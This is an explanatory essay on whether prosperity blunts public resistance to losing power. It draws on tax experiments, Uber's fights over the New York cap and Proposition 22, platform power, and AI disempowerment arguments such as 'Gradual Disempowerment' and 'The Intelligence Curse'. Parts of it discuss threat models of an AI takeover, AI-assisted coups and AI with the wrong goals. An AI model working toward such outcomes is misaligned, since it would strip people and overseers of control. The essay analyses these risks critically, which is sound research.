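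People who go to a meeting are demanding a say, which falls short of resisting a shift in power. Weigel's results also show only that taxed citizens asked for more from the government, not that it had to give them anything, as European kings once had to. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, points out that many residents were being asked for property tax for the first time, and that the effect may fade as they get used to it.

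### Whose money it is

Six experiments in Ghana and Uganda give less support to the idea that taxes have a special effect on political demands. Brandon de la Cuesta and three other political scientists compared how people reacted to the possible misuse of taxes, oil revenue and foreign aid, and found little difference in their willingness to hold the government to account. They argue that where taxes did matter, it was because people felt the money belonged to them, and that people can feel the same way about oil or aid.

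These results do not necessarily conflict with those from Kananga. De la Cuesta and colleagues mostly changed how they described public money, whereas the Congolese government sent tax collectors to people's doors. A few sentences about the source of a budget may be too little to change how somebody thinks about the state. It is harder to explain why Paler's campaign had an effect, since it also relied on changing how people thought about public money. Indonesians may have found it easier to believe that the money was theirs, or the longer campaign may have made more of an impression.

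Alvarado et al. (2024) directly tested whether people feel that public money is theirs, in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They told some people that the local budget came from taxes and others that it came from mining fees, while keeping its size the same. They also tried to make some of these people feel that the money was their own, which was easier with taxes than with mining fees. But many residents were barely aware of paying taxes, which weakened their sense of owning tax revenue too. A sales tax hidden in the price of food may therefore do little to make people watch the government, even if it takes a large share of their income.

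A dividend could give people this sense of ownership without a tax, because a yearly cheque is hard to overlook. But people may guard the cheque more closely than the rest of the public money, as in Alaska.

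## Consumers who defend the companies they depend on

Shoppers who saved money on Chinese imports could not easily tell where the saving came from, but people who take a cheap Uber ride know which company provided it. Uber can also message them as soon as a politician threatens the service, as it did in New York in 2015 and in California in 2020. Both times, it avoided the rule it opposed.

The people who gained from Uber and the people who lost power to it were mostly different. Riders got cheap, convenient transport, while drivers had little say over their pay and city governments lost some control over traffic and taxis. Conflicts over Uber are therefore better evidence about whether people who benefit from a company will defend it as it gains power over others than about whether material gains calm the people losing power.

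### How convenience turns into influence

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) use the term platform power for the political influence a company gains because many consumers depend on its service. Amazon, Uber and Google became part of people's daily routines, often before regulators had written rules for them. Many politicians never proposed strict rules because they expected voters to blame them for taking the service away.

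Political scientists had mostly studied two other kinds of business influence. Companies can lobby and donate to campaigns, or they can threaten to invest elsewhere, which makes politicians fear for jobs. This threat matters less for Google and Facebook, which employ relatively few people and would hardly stop investing in their own platforms because of a new regulation, and politicians fear it less than they fear the companies' users.

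Older companies rarely had customers who both liked them and depended on them. Americans once depended on US Steel but felt no affection for it, and people love Lego but can live without it. Customers also depend on their electricity company, but they want the state to control it because they worry that it will overcharge them. In a 2018 survey across many countries, 74 per cent of people trusted technology companies to do what is right, compared with 54 per cent for financial services.

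Low prices can also make customers reluctant to help a company's workers. Culpepper and Thelen argue that Amazon's fast, cheap delivery relies on harsh working conditions, and that customers are unlikely to campaign against those conditions because doing so would mean accepting some of the blame.

### When customers think as citizens

Culpepper and Thelen expect users to stop protecting a company in two situations. The first is when an issue puts the company's interests in direct conflict with theirs. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms, and the resulting anger helped strengthen a European privacy law that had attracted little public interest. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data, California's legislature passed a privacy law within a week.

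In the second, people start to think as citizens instead of customers. Danish taxi companies argued that Uber was cheap partly because many of its drivers evaded tax. The country's largest union then paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman", whose mother-in-law in a nursing home showed him what untaxed rides would do to public services. The videos were viewed over 2.4 million times in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017, blaming new taxi rules.

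An experiment in Japan supports the idea that such framing matters. People prompted to think of themselves as consumers were up to 9 per cent more likely to support free trade. But nobody measured how Danes thought of themselves before and after the videos, and without that evidence it is easy to infer from the outcome that people thought as customers where Uber won and as citizens where it lost. Danish unions were also strong, and Thelen told Good Authority that platforms find it harder to prevail where unions can influence labour standards. The Danish result may therefore owe as much to the unions' leverage as to their videos.

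Where the users vote also matters. Uber's riders mostly live in the cities that regulate it, whereas Airbnb's guests live elsewhere. This may be why many mayors have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber, and why Airbnb took its case to the European Union, where its guests are voters too.

### Uber and the New York cap

In July 2015 New York had about 21,000 Uber cars and about 13,000 yellow taxis. Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of large car-hire companies to 1 per cent while the city studied congestion for a year. Uber responded by adding a "de Blasio" option to its app. According to Digiday, the option showed riders long waits or no cars, and Uber urged them in a message to email the mayor's office. Business Insider reported that Uber also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall.

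Uber also used conventional methods, including a $3 million advertising campaign that accused the mayor of serving the yellow taxi owners who had donated to him. WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race* reports that Uber had also spent over $200,000 on lobbyists in eighteen months and made automated calls to residents of key council districts.

The day before the council was due to vote, the city dropped the cap in exchange for a four-month study and more data from Uber. Council staff insisted that the cap would have passed, according to WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal* (2015). But WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles. What's Changed?*, a 2018 New York Times article, reports that the cap did not have enough support.

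In a poll that August reported by Fox Business, 65 per cent of the city's voters thought taxi donations were behind the attempts to limit Uber, and only 18 per cent thought they were in the city's best interest. The mayor's disapproval rating had risen from 40 to 44 per cent since May, but his approval rating was still 44 per cent (Fortune, 2015). The polls therefore show little sign that he lost supporters over the fight.

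In a poll that Newsday reported that autumn, 43 per cent of voters had a favourable opinion of Uber and 16 per cent an unfavourable one, but only 21 per cent had used it. At least half of those who liked Uber had therefore never used it. They may have hoped to use it, heard about it from friends or believed its advertisements, but they did not depend on it.

In August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licences for a year, and passed minimum pay rules for drivers. At least six taxi drivers had killed themselves in the preceding months, and their friends and families partly blamed how hard it was to earn a living among so many cars. Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had opposed the first cap, did not oppose this one. The council's speaker kept stressing that existing cars would stay on the road, so riders had less to lose than in 2015. *The politics of platform capitalism* (Seidl,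 2022) analysed the public debate over Uber in New York and concluded that regulation succeeds when its supporters can build a broad coalition, which depends partly on the story they tell.

Uber's campaign delayed the cap by three years, which gave the company time to grow. City & State reports that about 77,000 cars worked with Uber by the end of 2018, more than three times as many as when the first cap failed.

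### Proposition 22

In 2019 California passed a law that required companies to treat many of their contractors as employees, with rights such as overtime and sick pay. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded by putting Proposition 22 on the November 2020 ballot, a measure that would let them keep their drivers as contractors. In return they promised some benefits, including at least 120 per cent of the minimum wage for time spent on a job, but not for time spent waiting for one.

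Uber threatened to stop operating in California if the measure failed, and sent messages about the vote through its app. This threat is hard to classify as purely platform power or purely a threat to withdraw investment, because riders stood to lose a service and drivers stood to lose an income.

The measure passed by about 59 to 41 per cent, with nearly 10 million votes in favour. The companies had spent about $200 million, then a record for a California ballot measure, and their opponents, mainly unions, about $20 million. Some voters probably wanted to protect cheap rides. Others may have thought that drivers preferred flexible work, or believed the advertisements presenting the measure as good for drivers. The result alone does not show how many voters had each of these reasons.

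Voters also gave up some of their own control, because their elected representatives could amend Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths majority in each house of the legislature. California's supreme court upheld the measure in 2024. Drivers and their unions then sought the right to unionise and bargain collectively, which the state granted to ride-hailing drivers in October 2025, though they remained contractors.

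### Loyal users or campaign money

Uber had both loyal users and plenty of money in New York and California, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. A 2012 contest in Washington, DC, suggests that loyal users could be effective before Uber had much money to spend. Uber was still a small company, but its users sent more than 50,000 emails to politicians there within 24 hours. Metropolitics' *Ride Hailing Away from Democracy* describes this as a successful campaign against local regulation.

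Uber and Lyft spent over $8 million on a 2016 referendum in Austin to avoid fingerprint checks for drivers, but lost by 56 to 44 per cent. About 87,000 people voted, so the companies spent more than $90 per vote cast, compared with about $12 in California. Fortune (2016) called Austin a notable exception because Uber rarely lost. Uber stopped serving the city, but returned a year later after the Texas legislature overrode the local rules.

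Emails sent through an app are weak evidence of how strongly people feel, since sending one takes a few seconds and the company writes the message. Besides mobilising its users, Uber spent lavishly on lobbying around the world, according to leaked company records that ICIJ and other news organisations published as the Uber Files. These fights are also among Uber's best known, and the company may have won or lost many others without a user campaign or heavy spending.

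### Governments that regulated anyway

Uber's popularity did not protect it everywhere. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen) compares the United States, Germany and Sweden, where responses ranged from a warm welcome to legal bans. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) finds that in New York, Madrid and Berlin the company often adapted to local regulations while continuing to challenge them. In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage and holiday pay. Uber began paying both, and people in Britain kept using it.

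Culpepper and Thelen predicted that courts and competition authorities would pose the biggest threat to the platforms, because they don't depend on users' votes. American court rulings have partly supported this prediction. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, but the following year declined to make it sell its web browser, Chrome. Another judge rejected the government's competition case against Facebook's owner, Meta, in November 2025.

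Elected politicians in Europe have been bolder than the theory suggests. In 2022 the European Parliament approved the Digital Markets Act by 588 votes to 11. Among other things, the act prohibits the largest platforms from favouring their own services in search rankings. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. Most of the companies it covered were American, which made them easier targets. The rules also let people keep their favourite services and promised them more choice. Culpepper and Thelen had acknowledged that consumers might welcome such regulation, so platform power may mainly protect companies against rules that users would see as a loss.

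### Workers who gain from new technology

Technology can also benefit people through their pay. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed 61,071 British workers between 1997 and 2017. For each worker they recorded how much digital capital (computers, communications equipment, software and databases) the worker's industry had per employee that year. They then estimated:

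outcome = effect of digital capital per employee (separately for six levels of education) + a constant for each person in each industry + year + age + chance

The constant means that the method compares each worker with themselves in other years. For example, a graduate working in insurance might become more supportive of the government as insurers buy a lot of software, while a similar graduate working in hotels, where little has changed, does not. Digital technology would then be a plausible reason for the difference.

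British governments might also have favoured certain industries in ways that won their workers' votes and encouraged those industries to buy computers. To allow for this, Gallego and colleagues made a second set of estimates, in which they predicted each British industry's digital capital from that of the same industry in the United States. The table shows the effects of an extra £1,000 of digital capital per employee, a large change of about 1.4 within-industry standard deviations. Where the study reports two slightly different figures, the table gives both.

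| Outcome | Graduates | Graduates, using US data | No qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly take-home pay | 35p to 40p higher | 44p higher | 16p to 19p lower |
| Voting in general elections | 0.6 to 0.8 points higher | 1.4 points higher | No clear effect |
| Support for the Conservatives | 0.6 points higher | 2.2 points higher | 0.6 points lower |
| Support for a governing party | 1.5 points higher | 2.9 points higher | No clear effect |

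About 61 per cent of the workers had at least A levels, the exams British pupils take at 18, and these workers earned more as their industries digitalised. The least educated workers lost pay, and those with no qualifications appeared to become more supportive of the UK Independence Party, though this estimate is very imprecise.

This is the closest evidence that ordinary winners of technological change help keep the existing political order stable. The effects are small, but they could build up over years of investment. They were clearest after 2010, when the Conservatives were in government. Labour did not gain significantly from digitalisation while it was in office, perhaps because better-paid workers liked having a successful government but preferred the Conservatives' economic policies.

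Pay may not explain all of the effect. Digitalisation did not raise pay for workers whose highest qualifications were GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, yet they became about 0.7 points more likely to support a governing party, or 2.1 points using the American data. The study covers only people with a link to an industry, so it leaves out many who had lost their jobs and given up looking.

The graduates were probably gaining leverage as well as money, because new technology made their skills more useful to employers. They had little reason to resist a change that strengthened their position. The study therefore gives no basis for predicting how the same people would vote if technology raised their incomes but made their employers need them less.

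### Deference that lasts while the service is good

Most of the riders who emailed Mayor de Blasio probably just wanted to get home cheaply. Few were agreeing to give a company power over their city, since people consent to a loss of control only if they know what they are giving up and could have refused. Politicians who defer to a platform are responding to the wish for cheap rides, and may stop deferring if the company raises its prices or its service gets worse.

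Continued use is poor evidence of consent. In a poll just after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, 56 per cent of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least, yet the Blavatnik School of Government notes that Facebook kept succeeding financially even after a $5 billion fine. People who distrusted Facebook still had friends there, just as many people who fear AI still use it. *How Amazon Branded Convenience and Normalized Monopoly*, in The MIT Press Reader, introduces the work of the communication scholar Emily West. She argues that Amazon prefers its customers not to notice how big it is, and people can't consent to power they haven't noticed.

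Customers may also lose leverage over a company before they become dissatisfied with it. If a cheap service drives local taxis or shops out of business, customers who later turn against the company will have fewer alternatives.

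## The argument that AI wealth could come with a loss of public power

If AI took over most of the work that employers and governments now need people to do, a whole population could end up like customers who turn against a platform but have nowhere else to go. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone.

### Why institutions need people

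People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers. Companies therefore mostly make things that people want, and pay people to make them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this second kind of influence because nobody has seen a society without it.

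Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
2. AI becomes able to do more of this work. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind other countries.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. Strikes and boycotts also lose force.
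4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and so win laws and public attitudes that let them automate more.
5. Eventually people have too little influence to reverse the process, and perhaps too few resources to survive.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and administer the law. A government funded by taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools. A government that relies on soldiers has to avoid enraging their families, and some soldiers may refuse an order to shoot. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply a law. AI could reduce each kind of dependence if taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, machines did much of the policing and fighting, and AI systems drafted laws too complicated for people to understand.

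The third step has too little historical support. Governments have shared power for many reasons, including party rivalry, and the evidence on oil states is mixed. But those states show that a government can at least survive for decades while collecting little tax from its people.

### Growing richer while losing influence

In the more extreme outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the milder one, people remain rich through investments, redistribution or a basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks. The economy would grow and appear prosperous, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power".

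This is a passing remark, made without evidence. It also differs from the idea that money makes people content. Contented people may see that they are losing power and not mind, whereas people who are unaware of the loss might object if somebody told them, so better information would help only those who are unaware.

They expect weak resistance mainly because people would have no institutions left that could protect them, rather than because people would be prosperous. Redistribution, for example, would make citizens depend more on the state at the same time as the state came to depend less on them.

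Rising wages could also mislead workers about automation. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers who judged it by their pay would be most reassured shortly before the collapse. Davies's J-curve predicts anger when wages collapse, but by then employers might have little need for these workers.

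Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedbacks that make matters worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of AI could cause a major social conflict before AI had taken over much of the economy, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". In that case prosperity would not have hidden the loss of public power. Jedlička's historical analogies make early conflict plausible but can't show how likely it is.

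### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten the organisations' hold on power. If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, people would no longer bring in money. Governments could live on taxes from AI companies, as oil states live on oil, and would gain little from educating their citizens.

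Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of it in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

People who make this argument mostly predict that governments will neglect people, leaving them poor. If so, there would be no material gain to blunt resistance. But some oil states have neglected their people while others have provided for them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

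The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats rulers face. They argue that rulers share oil money when they fear revolt, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an AI-rich autocracy, because rulers could later withdraw the benefits, and surveillance and armed drones might make revolt hopeless.

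*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI models process, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about at least Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The paper's advice to pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after people makes sense whether those people would be poor or comfortable.

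One reader of *the intelligence curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what resource wealth does. The reply cited the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions. Karl's argument explains the theory but does not answer the objection to the comparison. Another reader thought the public was more likely to lose power through an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying than through economic irrelevance. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter economically.

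### Where AI differs from oil

Oil is valuable because nobody can manufacture more of it cheaply, but if several AI companies offer similar models, competition should push prices towards costs and leave little rent for anyone to collect or tax. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, treats who will receive the gains as a hard economic question, and cites work by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect more concentration, because only a few companies can afford to train the best models. They also expect most income to go eventually to the owners of the computers and robots that AI needs. If they are right, competition between AI makers would mainly shift the rent to those owners. Consumers would get cheaper services,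 but this would not make employers need workers again.

Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, whereas many AI companies sell to people in their own country. A government that taxed those companies would still depend indirectly on residents having money to spend. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could eventually trade mainly with each other.

Another difference is that governments usually own the oil, while private companies own most of the leading AI. A government that relied on taxes from these companies would have to keep them happy, so the public might lose power to shareholders and executives as well as to officials. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. Income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public shares more than 0.9. If foreigners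 own the AI, a country may not receive the rent at all. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. But the Swedish wage-earner funds showed that shares can bring in money without giving anyone much say over a company.

Many citizens of rich countries also start with power that people in the Gulf never had. *How to Count AIs* points out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. A person no employer needs still has the same vote as everyone else and can take the government to court. Drago and Laine accept that established democracies have mostly escaped the political harm of oil, and think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the harm of AI too. But in Norway, one of those democracies, people still work and pay taxes. No country has tested whether voting rights last when the government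 needs neither work nor taxes from most of its people. Venezuela's voters lost much of their power after forty years of democracy.

AI could weaken the public more than oil has in one respect, by reducing the state's need for workers. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and oil workers, and strikes by Iran's oil workers helped to bring down the shah. An AI economy might depend on the electricians and technicians who keep data centres running, but only until robots could do their jobs.

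### Loss of power to a few people, or to AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax away more than half. Political leaders and company bosses would keep their formal authority and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of danger. Because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, their heads should be able to agree to avoid competition that would remove them from power.

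The critic guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. This is a personal estimate from rough notes. Even if it is right, the public's problem largely remains, since a household that loses its influence gains little when a few hundred executives and officials keep theirs.

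The critic also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that reliably serves people's interests, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. An AI might do better, just as an adult makes better decisions than a ten-year-old. Everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing such AI delegates, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to.

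People who delegate a decision keep control of it as long as they can take it back. Someone who hires a lawyer can give new instructions or find another lawyer. If citizens could do the same with the AI systems that ran their government, they would keep their influence even if they rarely used it. Otherwise, they would have lost control, however good the decisions were. It also matters whom the AI serves, because a system that faithfully serves its owner may do nothing for the public.

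### A basic income and the pace of automation

Sharing AI wealth would not necessarily slow the loss of workers' leverage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A company that lays off a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker's lost spending hurts every company in the industry.

With their illustrative values, a task costs $100 with a worker and $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The laid-off worker earns back $30 of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 in the industry, so the industry's sales fall by $35. If seven companies share the market equally, the one that automated the task bears only $5 of that loss.

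Suppose the cost of adapting AI to a task rises evenly from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each company will automate until this cost reaches $65, which means 65 per cent of its tasks. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales, stop at 35 per cent and all earn more. But each company earns more by automating the extra tasks whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement would not hold. The table applies the model's formulas to three policies and to the case with no policy.

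| Policy | Sales lost per automated task | Share of tasks that companies automate | Share that would maximise their joint profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | $35 | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income for everyone | $35 | 65% | 35% |
| Benefits that raise the share of lost pay replaced from 30% to 60% | $20 | 67% | 50% |
| Tax of $30 on each automated task | $35 | 35% | 35% |

The basic income does not change the figures in the table because people receive it whether or not they have a job. It raises total spending, but the next layoff still saves $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. A tax on profits also leaves automation unchanged, since the choice that earns the most before the tax still earns the most after it. Benefits for laid-off workers protect the industry's sales, but they give companies slightly more reason to automate. Only the tax on automation makes employers keep more workers.

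Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against applying this finding to all forms of basic income. They think a basic income would raise living standards while "buying time" for policies that change companies' incentives. Their model has no elections or unions, so it cannot show whether people would use that time to demand such policies. If laid-off workers find better-paid jobs, the model's result reverses and companies automate too slowly.

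Competition makes the problem worse in this model, because a monopoly would lose the full $35 in sales and stop at 35 per cent even without a tax. So competition between companies that use AI could speed up the loss of workers' leverage, even as competition between AI makers lowered prices.

### When waiting becomes costly

The value of buying time depends partly on what happens to people's leverage in the meantime. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can respond to gradual problems as they appear, when they will understand them better and have more powerful AI to help. It adds that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to act. A sudden AI takeover or coup might leave no chance to respond, so the critique recommends working on those dangers first. Kulveit and colleagues, however, fear that gradual change could itself disable the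 usual ways of correcting course.

An illustration with invented numbers shows when delay matters. Suppose the public's leverage starts at 100 and falls by 10 per cent a year, and resistance succeeds only if leverage is at least 60. After t years:

leverage = 100 × 0.9ᵗ

If people act in year 3, their leverage is 73 and they succeed. If a yearly payment keeps them quiet until year 7, their leverage is 48 and they fail, even if they are as angry and organised as they would have been in year 3. If their leverage had stayed constant, the delay would not have affected their chances.

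| Year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 5% a year | Half falls 10% a year, half is constant | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 73 | 86 | 86 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 77 | 80 | 100 |
| 7 | 48 | 70 | 74 | 100 |

The fourth column represents a public that gets half its leverage from work and half from votes, and whose votes keep their full force. This public can still succeed in year 7 and for several years after. In the simple case, where leverage declines at a single rate, waiting from year 3 to year 7 turns success into failure only if that rate is between about 7 and 16 per cent a year. At slower rates the public can still succeed in year 7, and at faster rates it would fail even in year 3.

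The result depends on several other assumptions. The example gives people only one attempt, although an early failure might teach them how to succeed later. It also keeps the requirement at 60. Waiting would not hurt people if they learned to organise better and needed only 45 by year 7, but better surveillance could raise the requirement above 60. Finally, the example assumes that the payment doesn't affect leverage. In practice, it might make people more independent, as the business grants in Uganda seem to have done, or make them afraid of losing the money.

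The most doubtful assumption is that the payment postpones resistance. Americans who received $1,000 a month from a charity were about as politically active as the comparison group, though they were not facing a loss of control.

How fast leverage falls also depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative, but think human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If they are right, the public has longer to act. But there would still be a deadline, since leverage that starts at 100 and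 falls by 5 per cent a year drops below 60 in year 10.

Kapoor and colleagues consider institutions an important source of stability but want serious reforms to them. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to resistance that only protects the status quo, as they think some opposition to self-driving cars does. Yet some of the obstacles they list, such as professional norms and political pushback, also give people leverage. A hospital that cannot use AI without its doctors' cooperation has to bargain with them. Reforms that removed the need for their cooperation could bring patients better care sooner, but the doctors would lose some bargaining power unless the reforms gave them another way to influence the hospital.

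## What people ask for as AI spreads

People who expect AI to weaken their position might ask for money, work, or a say in how companies develop and use it. Money is a material gain, and a say is a form of control. Work has usually provided some of both, because workers earn a wage and can withhold their labor. Since late 2024, researchers and pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people about money and work, but much less about control.

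### The price of leaving a job

Most workers would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, according to *What is Work For?*, which surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs, who wrote the paper, works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. He offered the 7,106 people who had jobs a hypothetical income for life if they left them. They would keep benefits such as health care and a pension. The first offer was 60 per cent of their salary, and each refusal raised it by 10 percentage points, up to 120 per cent.

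Just over half would leave for 80 per cent of their salary or less, and about 75 per cent would leave for their full salary, but 20 per cent would stay even if offered 120 per cent. The share who refused every offer was 29 per cent in India, where the online sample was mostly urban and highly educated, and 16 to 18 per cent in the other three countries.

Jacobs describes the choice with a simple model:

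income needed to leave = salary + (value of working beyond pay − value of not working beyond income) ÷ α

Here α is the value of an extra unit of income, which converts the value of purpose, company and status into money. Someone who earns $50,000 and would leave for $40,000 expects the benefits of not working to outweigh the losses, apart from pay, by $10,000 a year. This was the more common case, since about 65 per cent would leave for 90 per cent of their salary or less. For someone on the same salary who refuses $60,000, the job is worth at least $10,000 a year beyond its pay. An expected pay rise could also explain the refusal, but younger workers, who usually have more rises ahead of them, would leave for less than older ones.

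The offer concerned income and did not mention leverage. One worker leaving changes little for anyone else, but if three-quarters of workers left, they could no longer threaten to strike and would depend on whoever paid their income. The survey does not show whether people would still accept the offer after thinking about this.

Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept less income to leave their jobs, with the amount falling by 2 to 4 per cent of their salary for each standard deviation of extra perceived risk. Workers who expect to lose their jobs anyway give up less by agreeing to leave, so a government or employer might be able to buy their consent for less once the threat became obvious. But the perceived risk may not be what lowers the amount, because generally pessimistic people might both expect to lose their jobs and settle for less.

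### Why people work and how they see politics

Jacobs divided most of the workers into four groups by what they said mattered most in a job. A third worked mainly for purpose, 26 per cent for pay and benefits, 23 per cent for the company of others, and 17 per cent for status. The groups were spread fairly evenly across income levels and office and manual work. Of those who worked for purpose, 23 per cent refused every offer, compared with 14 per cent of those who worked for pay.

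People who worked for status would quit their jobs for the smallest basic income, and 55 per cent of them would use it to look for other work or start a business. A basic income might therefore help them compete for status, but only if other people still wanted what they had to offer.

In the survey, workers motivated by pay were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to their country's politics. But people who thought AI would replace their own job were, if anything, less pessimistic about its political effects than others. Many of them expected AI to create more work in their industry, so they may have expected to change jobs rather than become unnecessary.

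People who expected AI to harm jobs across a whole industry were much more pessimistic, and this link was stronger among those who worked for purpose, companionship or status than among those who worked for pay. In Britain, workers who expected such harm were also more likely to say the political and economic system is rigged. This fits the idea that money makes up for only part of the loss, which might help explain Gingrich's finding that benefits did little to win back voters threatened by automation.

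These are correlations from a single survey. People who already distrust politicians may expect the worst from AI, and people with dull jobs may say they work for pay because the job offers nothing else. Pessimism about AI also doesn't necessarily mean political resistance. Expecting AI to take one's own job had no clear link with planning to vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four groups.

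### Using AI and worrying about it

People can benefit from AI and still worry about its future effects. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a 2026 survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 72 per cent said AI had noticeably or profoundly improved their daily lives, but 60 per cent expected it to reduce the number of good jobs over the next decade. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32 per cent must have given both answers, since the shares total 132 per cent.

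The participants do not represent the world's population. The organisers recruited them online, 67 per cent were under 35, and almost all encountered AI at least weekly. The survey is therefore better evidence that people can benefit from AI and still worry about it than of how many people do both. It also can't show whether people would have worried more if AI had not been useful to them.

The survey asked people to choose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central to life. Respondents preferred guaranteed jobs by 52 to 39 per cent. Supporters of jobs mostly talked about purpose, identity and contact with others, but few were defending their current jobs. Only 27 per cent said theirs met their own definition of a good job.

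This result is compatible with Jacobs's finding that most workers would leave their jobs if they were still paid their full salary. A person may be happy to leave a disappointing job and still not want to live in a society without work. And Jacobs asked about an income people could take alone, while their friends and neighbours presumably kept working.

The answers about money also changed with the question. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent of respondents chose free public services and 10 per cent chose cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent wanted cash sent straight to people, and only 9 per cent wanted government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want services but do not trust governments to provide them. Of the respondents, 56 per cent distrusted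 their government to do what is right. Some may also have accepted services from their own government but not wanted a global fund to give money to other governments.

The survey is unusual in asking who should run such a fund. Once the fund reached global scale, 69 per cent wanted a large representative council in charge. Many of them apparently did not want to elect its members, since only 34 per cent of respondents favoured elections, while 48 per cent wanted to choose members mainly for their expertise and 11 per cent favoured government appointment.

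### Support for intervention and willingness to act

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024 to find out why politicians were saying so little about AI when many voters were worried. Among participants who received no political message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three online petitions.

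The other participants read one of three randomly assigned statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. The petitions contained similar arguments. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers compared with reading no statement.

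| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |

Messages that raised the issue and included some good news made people less willing to sign. The warning alone made more people want intervention, but it did not make more people willing to act.

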